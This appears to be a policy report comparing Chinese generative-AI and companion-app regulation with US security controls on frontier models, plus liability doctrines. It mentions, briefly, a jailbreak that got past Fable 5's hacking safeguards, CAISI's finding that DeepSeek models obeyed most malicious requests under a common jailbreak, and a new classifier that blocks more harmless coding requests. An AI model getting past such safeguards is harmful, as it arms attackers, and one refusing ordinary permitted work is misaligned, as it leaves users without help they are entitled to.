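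The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办). *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty* (Ma, 2024) describes it as a political regulator that reports directly to Xi and can sacrifice short-term economic gains to protect the party. The CAC began with online content and cybersecurity and later took on data protection and AI, the kind of quiet expansion that the Paris School studies. Economic agencies mainly handle local AI policy, in a system where officials are promoted partly for outperforming other cities.

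### Two kinds of securitization

Jinghan Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The needs of regime security, rivalry between great powers and old anxieties about technological weakness made the message easier to accept. Beijing needed cities to spend money and companies to invest, not a parliamentary vote like the one Tony Blair had to win over Iraq.

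According to Singer and Sheehan, China's share of worldwide equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, the year Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Security framing doesn't fully explain the increase, since the state already had a large system of venture capital funds that it could redirect to AI. There was also very little regulation in those years. When China first framed AI as a security issue, the aim was to speed up its development, and Zeng warned that this could turn the industry inward and damage the ambitions it was meant to serve.

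Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made Chinese leaders anxious about losing ground to the United States and about threats to ideology and the regime. The government therefore had reason to help developers compete and to control what their products tell people, and it did both.

### The 2023 measures

The CAC had already written rules for recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, and for deepfakes, in force from January 2023. Its April 2023 draft on generative AI was much harsher and required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have guaranteed. Singer and Sheehan report that scholars publicly proposed specific changes while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services,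 published in July and in force from August 15, 2023, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A bank can give its staff a chatbot for drafting reports, and a laboratory can experiment with an unreleased model, without having to follow the measures. This boundary makes sense if the main worry is what millions of people read. It is less suited to frontier risks, because a developer could train a model with dangerous cyber capabilities and use it internally without having any duties under the measures. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers many tools that companies use on their own staff.

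Services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" face the heaviest duties. Their providers must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. These criteria concern a product's possible influence on society, so they can cover a chatbot that has not harmed any user.

### What a company must do before launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to release a companion app in December 2026. It has to go through these steps:

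1. If it trained its own model, it files the service with the CAC through the local internet office. If it calls another company's filed model, it only registers the app locally.
2. It assesses the app's safety and sends a report to the provincial internet office. The report covers training data, responses to users in crisis, protection of minors and elderly people, and the handling of complaints.
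3. It files its algorithm with the authorities if the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require this.
4. It submits the app to an app store, which must check the assessment and filings before listing it.
5. It displays the model's name and its filing or registration number in the app or on the product page.

The provider must repeat the assessment when the app reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when new technology significantly changes the service.

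The registry has grown quickly. The figures below combine Singer and Sheehan's counts with MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the CAC's November 20 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Period | New filings | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

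Another 955 apps or functions that run on filed models had completed local registration by the end of October, more than twice as many as ten months earlier. The procedure clears about fifty services a month, so it is far from a ban. But the notices list only services that completed registration, so outsiders cannot calculate how many applications failed or how many companies never applied.

Filing times also vary. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Beijing's internet office had cut the average to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance, and that 216 models had completed filing there. Two months is a third of Ernie Bot's wait in 2023, but longer than the six weeks of testing in the worked example on the American lead.

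### Labels and companions

In March 2025 regulators adopted labelling rules that took effect that September. Services must put a visible notice on AI-generated content so that viewers know it is artificial, and hide a second label in the file's metadata so that platforms and officials can identify it later. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, lists a February 2026 campaign by internet regulators against false information that carried no AI label.

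The rules on companion apps took effect on July 15, 2026, following a draft of December 27, 2025, and adoption on April 10, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued them with four other bodies, including the police ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers the filing system.

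The final text is narrower than the draft. The draft, 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered products that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final version covers them only if the emotional interaction is continuous. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the final version also excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research where they involve no such interaction. Like the 2023 measures, it applies only to services for the public.

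Companies within that scope may not offer any minor a virtual partner or family member. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services, and the version for minors must include time limits and let parents block characters and restrict spending. If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The app must let users leave easily and may not keep talking to stop them. When users show signs of dependence, the company must remind them that the content comes from a machine and tell them when they have used the app for two hours without a break.

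In China, the fifteen-year-old in the hypothetical case could not legally have had an AI partner, though an AI friend with settings for minors might have been allowed. The company would have had to assess the app for risks to minors before releasing it, as the hypothetical bill requires.

### Duties to users and duties to the state

Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists three stated aims of the companion rules: healthy development of the industry, national security and the public interest, and the rights of individuals and organisations. Many of the duties in the rules serve more than one aim.

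| Duty | Protection for users | Protection for political order |
|---|---|---|
| Banned content | Nothing that encourages suicide or uses emotional manipulation | No subversion, separatism or "historical nihilism", the party's term for histories that undermine its own |
| Age and identity checks | Separate minors from adult services | Can connect an account to a real person |
| Labels on AI content | Make fraud and fake images easier to spot | Make political rumours easier to spot and trace |
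| Training data checks | Lawful sources, protection against tampering | Conformity with "socialist core values" |
| Assessment before launch | Tests crisis response and safeguards for minors | Lets officials examine a service before it reaches the public |

The ban on virtual partners for minors mainly protects users, while the ban on subversive content protects the party. One clause of Article 8 protects both by forbidding services to draw out state secrets, trade secrets or personal information. It would cover a chatbot that coaxed a soldier into naming a base or a child into giving a home address.

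Security concerns may have made it easier for China to protect consumers. The CAC built its registration system in 2022, largely out of concern about control over information, and Singer and Sheehan describe how it adapted the system for generative AI. When regulators became worried about companion apps, the CAC already had an office to receive assessments and a team that knew how to question developers, so adding a check for minors took fairly little extra work. California passed a companion law without such a system, so security probably explains China's advance review better than its concern for children.

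The combination also has drawbacks for users. It protects what they tell a companion app, such as their political doubts, from advertisers much more than from the police. Companies may not share users' conversations with third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise, and they must keep network logs as the law requires.

The Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) also argue, in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, that the companion rules define key concepts poorly and use too crude a standard to identify vulnerable people. They want regulators to consider mental state as well as age. Under the current rules, a contented 17-year-old has special protection from the start, but a severely depressed 30-year-old gets help only once the app detects extreme emotions or dependence.

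### Enforcement

Between late April and early May 2026, reporters from the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps. *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026) reports that users could skip the "youth mode" with one tap, characters made sexual remarks, and one character told a user that no age was too young for love. The tests soon led a district internet office in Hangzhou to have the app EchoMe removed from sale, and another app, MoMood, to suspend its whole service from May 21. EchoMe had not returned by July 21. When MoMood reopened, minors had to give a guardian's details and could use only English practice and emotional counselling.

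Larger companies acted before the rules took effect. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would close their custom agents, characters that users could design and talk to, on July 15, and Tencent's Yuanbao closed its version on June 30. Doubao attributed the change to a product adjustment, but Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said in an interview with 宋 and 温 (2026), *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题*, that the main reasons were compliance costs and uncertainty about what counts as emotional interaction. Platforms had too many user-made characters to check one by one.

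That is strong evidence that the rules change what companies do, and some evidence that the rules do so clumsily. Users complained of losing characters they had long talked to, some of which were presumably harmless. When a rule is vague, closing a feature may be cheaper for a company than making it safe.

Compliance is still patchy. After July 15 the newspaper found an app that had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl. On July 20 the CAC announced a national campaign against such content. The Shanghai internet office had already removed 14,000 AI characters or agents. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers life and causes harm, so the power to suspend a service matters much more.

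Regulators seem to have paid closer attention to providers' political duties than to their duties to protect users, at least at first. Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on their answers to politically sensitive questions. Meanwhile, a youth mode that a child could skip with one tap stayed in place until a newspaper tested it, although the 2023 measures already required providers to prevent minors from becoming dependent on their services. The comparison is rough, because the reporters examined only a few apps and may well have chosen suspicious ones. If the pattern holds more generally, oversight was strictest on the issues that mattered least to consumers' safety.

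### When the rules loosen

Strictness has also changed over time. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods and argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically and economically strong and relaxes it when it feels weak.

| Period | View of China's position in AI | Economic growth | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% a year | Minimal |
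| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, especially in face recognition | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Strict |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softened |
| From early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek | 5.0% in 2025, slowing during the year | Signs of tightening |

The technology gap fits all four periods better than economic growth does. The economy was healthy before 2020, yet there were few rules. Growth slowed from 5.4% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4.5% in the last, but regulators still drafted the companion rules that December. In spring 2026 they added ethics reviews for risky AI work and consulted on rules for digital humans, which *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) treats as part of the same tightening. Four periods are too few to prove a pattern, though, and it is easy to infer that leaders felt confident from the fact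 that they regulated.

The third period is the most interesting for the shield claim because it roughly matches what the claim predicts, with the countries reversed. As American export controls threatened China's chip supply and Chinese leaders feared that the United States was pulling ahead, the CAC softened a rule on consumer chatbots. The planning agency also gained influence, signing the final measures directly after the CAC. But there were other reasons to soften the rule, since youth unemployment had reached 21.3% and critics had shown that part of the draft was unworkable. The final rule still required assessment and filing, so rivalry reduced the oversight of chatbots without removing it.

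Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may also tolerate chatbots because they have come to see them as less dangerous than social media. A chatbot answers one person at a time, while a forbidden post can spread to millions. A companion app that harms one teenager in private would worry a censor even less, so there is good reason not to expect concern for regime security to protect users by itself.

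Beijing also postponed a general AI law during the catch-up years and relied on separate rules for separate products. It has now returned to the idea. In October 2025 the legislature added a clause on AI safety and development to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 1, 2026, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2025). On November 3, 2026, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which noted that China still has no national law devoted to AI.

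Industry can expect support as well as duties. On the same day, NDRC officials said that between 2026 and 2030 they would deepen the "AI Plus" programme, which promotes AI across the economy (China Daily, *Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026). Even the companion rules encourage companies to expand into child care and company for the elderly, and they provide for test platforms for developers to try out services (郭, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, 2026). These policies affect many people, as China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year (China Daily, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*, 2026).

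## US security controls on frontier models and foreign AI

China wrote its chatbot rules largely out of concern for political order. The United States has no comparable registration law, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that the public had been using for three days. The shield claim predicts the opposite, but officials were worried about hacking, so they examined little else.

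### The order of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking abilities, only to selected companies and agencies so they could repair their own systems. The Trump administration then drafted an order on early government access to such models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that Donald Trump delayed the order because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. Early plans gave the government 90 days with each model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the final version, after lobbying, gave it 30 days. Framing AI as a security threat put the order on the agenda, and framing it as a race with China seems to have helped weaken the order.

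Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It sets out a voluntary process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
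3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations that run critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence, and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws. Both measures are meant to give defenders a head start over attackers.

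The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without congressional authority, and that the voluntary version has large gaps. The order does not define "trusted partner" or specify when the public must get access. The 30-day period covers only the time before release to partners, so the government and a developer could in principle restrict a model to a few organisations indefinitely.

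The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below it, as would a companion chatbot that was very good at keeping teenagers talking.

### A supplier that set limits

Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon from using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", making it the first American company to receive this designation. The digital rights group EFF says the label effectively banned agencies and government contractors from doing business with Anthropic and could have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. A preliminary injunction stopped the sanctions from taking effect, but the litigation continued.

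The military reasonably worries about relying on a tool that a supplier might switch off or restrict during an operation, but it could have bought from another company. EFF argues in a court brief that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public refusal.

On June 5 Trump issued a national security memorandum on the same problem. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a clause requiring security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. In this case, officials used security arguments to remove limits that a developer had placed on its own product. A week later, the government decided that the limits on another Anthropic product were too weak.

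### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 as a version of its most capable technology for general use, with safeguards meant to block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5, a related model with weaker safeguards, was available to far fewer customers. The dispute then moved quickly:

- **June 12.** At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to deny both models to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.
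- **June 26.** Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed under restriction.
- **June 30.** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.
- **July 1.** Fable 5 returned to users around the world.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as a recall of a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also called it a consumer model when he defended the government. Both sides therefore agreed that a national security measure had removed a consumer product, even though Americans could legally use it throughout.

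Before the controls ended, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate more closely with the government, according to DW. GovConWire lists four commitments, the first of which is to give the government access before release. Anthropic also added a classifier, a program that screens requests, and acknowledges that it blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick described the talks as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. In AI research, "alignment" usually means that a system reliably does what its developers or users intend, so Lutnick was either using the word loosely or describing a different goal.

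### Why the government acted

According to the official explanation, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House. In Sacks's account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials used export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the jailbreak made it possible to operate "a cyber weapon".

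Anthropic disputes the facts. It says the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to the company, the few minor vulnerabilities this exposed were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. It also says it received only verbal evidence from the government.

Critics suspect that the export controls were retaliation against Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, celebrated them as proof that he had been right to expel the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the model seriously frightened officials. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions another theory, that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecom company without the White House's permission.

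Later events partly support the security explanation. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration would have had little reason to restrict a competitor if it had only wanted to punish Anthropic. This evidence is inconclusive because Anthropic received an order rather than a request. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the weakness that led to a worldwide withdrawal was probably narrow.

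Officials may have acted because of a real jailbreak, while months of hostility could explain why they didn't give Anthropic more time. The evidence for the South Korean theory is much weaker.

The government's motive matters less for the shield claim than it does for Anthropic. If officials acted because they feared hacking, security framing led to real oversight of a consumer product, whereas if they acted from spite, security law gave them a convenient way to remove it. Either way, they did not act because a user had been deceived, manipulated or injured.

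### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a program for errors. The model runs on a server in the United States and sends a few paragraphs of text to Canada. Export law was written for transfers of goods, software and technical information, so it's unclear what Anthropic has exported.

| Possible export | Argument that it counts | Difficulty |
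|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | They never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would reach only some of its staff |
| The answer | It may contain information needed to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks | Most answers contain nothing of the kind, and the letter named the models, not particular answers |
| Access to the model | A foreign user gains its abilities | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

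The last and most serious difficulty for the government is that Commerce may lack the power to control remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on Commerce's website, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

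Commerce also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, to restrict all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given what the models can reportedly do, but no precedent for such a broad restriction.

The government's best reply is that access to a model can transfer some of its abilities without transferring its weights. In a process called distillation, a company asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to working backwards from a finished program to its source code. Programmers can sometimes do that, yet showing a foreigner the finished program inside the United States is not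 an export under the rules. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export.

A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to block. The government could therefore still apply the export theory to another model, and companies don't know whether a court would uphold it.

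### Licensing without published rules

The June order stated that it did not create a licensing system, under which a company needs the government's permission before it sells a product. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's later actions amounted to one in practice. After Anthropic's experience, OpenAI had good reason to accept the limits on GPT-5.6. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general release.

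This interpretation has support beyond Trump's opponents. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as a preapproval system, and adds that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", apparently including the administration. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of government approval to become the long-term default. RANE expects the restrictions to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

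One argument for the controls is that someone has to be able to stop a dangerous release. Fortune (2026) quotes a Commerce spokesman as saying the department had kept the United States in the lead while "safeguarding our security". The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block models that outside testers found unacceptably risky.

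The disagreement is therefore mostly about procedure. Amodei wanted independent assessment and protection against political favouritism, and Anthropic wanted a process set out in law. Commerce published no standard and sent a confidential letter that, according to Anthropic, contained no details of the danger. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and review by judges.

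The voluntary framework didn't settle the procedure. The White House announced in August that the framework was finished, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Press accounts such as *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describe tests of hacking capabilities. According to the AI Now Institute, only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, would see the details.

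Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on September 1 for documents on the administration's AI evaluation framework. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) notes that the administration had not disclosed the framework's legal basis. Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce key documents. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked for the framework to be published, according to Semafor.

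Some secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. But these risks don't justify hiding how long a review lasts, who decides or how a company can appeal. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to general-purpose models, and RUSI points out that a published law sets out its powers. Even China's internet regulator publishes its rules for generative AI and the names of services that have completed its filing procedure.

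Secrecy also makes abuse hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other, or quietly requiring changes to a chatbot's answers before allowing its release. There's no evidence that either has happened, but the public would have no way to find out.

### From "safety" to "security"

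The bodies that test AI models for governments had already changed direction. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after concern about advanced AI grew in 2023. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the Commerce Department turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) treats both changes as signs of securitization.

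When the British government announced the new name, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. That is partly fair, because severe risks had always been its main subject, but it had also studied harms to society, including bias.

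In March 2025, before the US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Wired reported that it had sent its outside research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". The agreement also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracking its origin, and asked researchers to reduce "ideological bias". When the Commerce Department announced CAISI, it named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the centre would evaluate.

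Both institutes therefore gave less attention to discrimination, and the American one also gave less to authenticating AI-generated images. These changes did not repeal any consumer protections, because neither institute was ever a regulator. They test models mostly by agreement with developers and publish some of the results. But governments have few people who can test an advanced model properly. If those people stop studying whether a model treats women or older applicants unfairly, regulators and courts will find it harder to get good evidence. This redirection of experts could weaken consumer oversight, and it happened without a vote in either legislature.

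Security framing is less clearly the cause of the American change. The Trump administration objected to work on bias mainly because it considered the work political, and it later made the same complaint about Colorado's AI Act.

### Controls on Chinese AI

The day after Anthropic withdrew its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and promised that no border could interrupt access to it, according to Lawfare. The US Commerce Department had no similar way to cut off people who downloaded it.

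American officials have restricted Chinese AI mostly within government. When DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, Texas and New York banned it from government devices, and members of Congress proposed a similar ban for federal ones. These rules protect official information and don't restrict private use of the app.

The US government also evaluates Chinese models. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains that the 2025 plan gave CAISI a part in assessing the security implications of foreign frontier AI. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives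 about four times as often as the American ones.

That last test covers what a chatbot tells ordinary people, which American security agencies otherwise mostly leave alone. They made an exception here because false claims matter to a security agency when a foreign government benefits from them. CAISI had less reason to test whether DeepSeek gave depressed users dangerous advice, although the app's American users might have cared more about that.

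Someone who types a secret into DeepSeek's app sends it to a company in China, but an American firm that runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own servers doesn't have to send anything abroad. These models still raise concerns about hidden weaknesses, built-in political slant and dependence on a foreign supplier. In a report of November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies were adopting them because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. The Record's account names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs fear that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

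Those proposals would not restrict most consumer products. A company could still build a companion app on a Chinese model and offer it to teenagers, as long as it didn't sell the app to the government. That limit is reasonable for a security agency, but it means that a ban on foreign AI in sensitive places is little indication of whether the remaining products are safe.

### The harms nobody on the security side examines

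Security framing has plainly produced oversight in the United States, and each authority looks for its own kind of danger.

| Authority | What it looks for | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Suppliers that might restrict military use | Exclude them from its contracts |
| NSA, under the June order | Advanced hacking capabilities | Decide that a model is a "covered frontier model" |
| Commerce Department | Foreign access to sensitive technology | Require an export licence |
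| CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and foreign models | Test models and advise |
| UK AI Security Institute | Severe risks and criminal misuse | Test models and advise |

If the hypothetical companion app had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working on June 12 or switched to another model. On July 1 it could have gone back to Fable 5, with a new filter that was better at refusing requests for hacking tools. The filter would have had no effect on a character that discouraged a lonely fifteen-year-old from talking to their parents. If the app had run on a small model that could not hack, the NSA would have had no reason to look at it.

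The British institute has done the most relevant work on the teenager's problem. It has studied persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots, but it can't order a company to change a product. None of the five authorities routinely checks consumer products for emotional dependence, sexual conversations with minors or discrimination by hiring software.

Security controls also don't protect users' privacy from AI companies, and can even reduce it. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could detect and study jailbreaks. This is a sensible way to catch hackers, but it also creates a record of whatever users told the model, including private information.

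Italy's data protection authority did something very similar to the US action in 2023, although Axios cites the research firm Gartner's claim that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using. The Italian authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data and to the lack of age checks, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The service returned with clearer privacy information and a step asking users to confirm their age. Both governments made a company withdraw a popular chatbot and change it, and the Italian changes dealt with children and privacy because a privacy regulator had asked for them.

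Other American authorities do look at these harms. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for effects on children, and several states have their own chatbot laws. Security oversight has not replaced that work, but it does not cover these harms either. A model can pass every test the security agencies set and still injure users, who must then rely on consumer regulators, state law and private lawsuits.

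## Liability for harm to consumers

Lawsuits are a stricter test of the shield claim than committee hearings, because a judge needs a legal doctrine that fits the facts to dismiss a lawsuit, while a legislator can vote against a bill out of a general worry about China. American law has four doctrines that can connect national security with protection from injury claims.

### Four American doctrines

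The government contractor defence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the manufacturer, Sikorsky, had designed the escape hatch badly. It opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law can block such a claim when:

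- the government approved reasonably precise specifications for the equipment
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Congress had never enacted this defence. The majority reasoned that contractors who had to pay for the government's design choices would refuse the work or raise their prices. This reasoning also limits the defence. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, and they happen to have outward-opening hatches, the government has no significant interest in the hatch design. The defence also doesn't normally apply if a company can obey both its contract and state law, for example by adding a safety feature to an air conditioner when the contract specifies only the cooling capacity. It usually comes up in cases about military accidents. In *Determan v. The Boeing Company*,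 a district court used it to rule for Boeing and two other contractors after a man died in the crash of an Osprey aircraft, and his parents appealed.

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects companies from liability when they follow government orders. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry to meet defence needs. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, nobody is liable for an act or omission "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The company must therefore show that obeying an order led to the harm. As of 2020, no court had explicitly held that section 707 shields a manufacturer from an injury claim.

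The Supreme Court set out the state secrets privilege, a rule of evidence, in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a B-29 bomber crash sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. Only the government can claim the privilege, the head of the department must consider the matter personally, and a judge must see a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The case then continues without the secret evidence, unless the secrets are so central that neither side can argue fairly without them. A federal appeals court dismissed *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010) for that reason, after five men accused a Boeing subsidiary of helping the CIA fly them to countries where interrogators tortured them. The privilege can therefore protect a private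 company even though the company cannot claim it.

Congress could preempt injury claims for security reasons, but federal preemption does not require a security argument. The clearest recent example is *Monsanto v. Durnell*, decided on June 25, 2026, in which the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 for the maker of the weedkiller Roundup (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The federal pesticide law expressly displaces state labelling requirements, and the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the product's label without a cancer warning, so a state jury could not hold the company liable for leaving one out. According to the law firm Dechert, the reasoning extends to products under similar statutes, such as over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. The reasoning depends on a clause that Congress wrote and on binding federal requirements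 for the product.

### A weedkiller and the national defence

The maker of the weedkiller Roundup also benefited from a security argument. In February 2026 Donald Trump used the Defense Production Act to secure the supply of glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient. His order, *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus*, confers "all immunity provided for in section 707" of the act. It also directs the agriculture secretary not to put any domestic producer's "corporate viability" at risk.

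The order is the closest American precedent for using a security designation to protect a consumer product from lawsuits, because households buy Roundup. Legal Planet's *More Pesticides Please!* (2026), by the UCLA law professor William Boyd, notes that cancer settlements over the product had already cost its makers more than $11 billion. Boyd argues that the order gives them virtually complete protection from new claims, though not from claims over past exposure.

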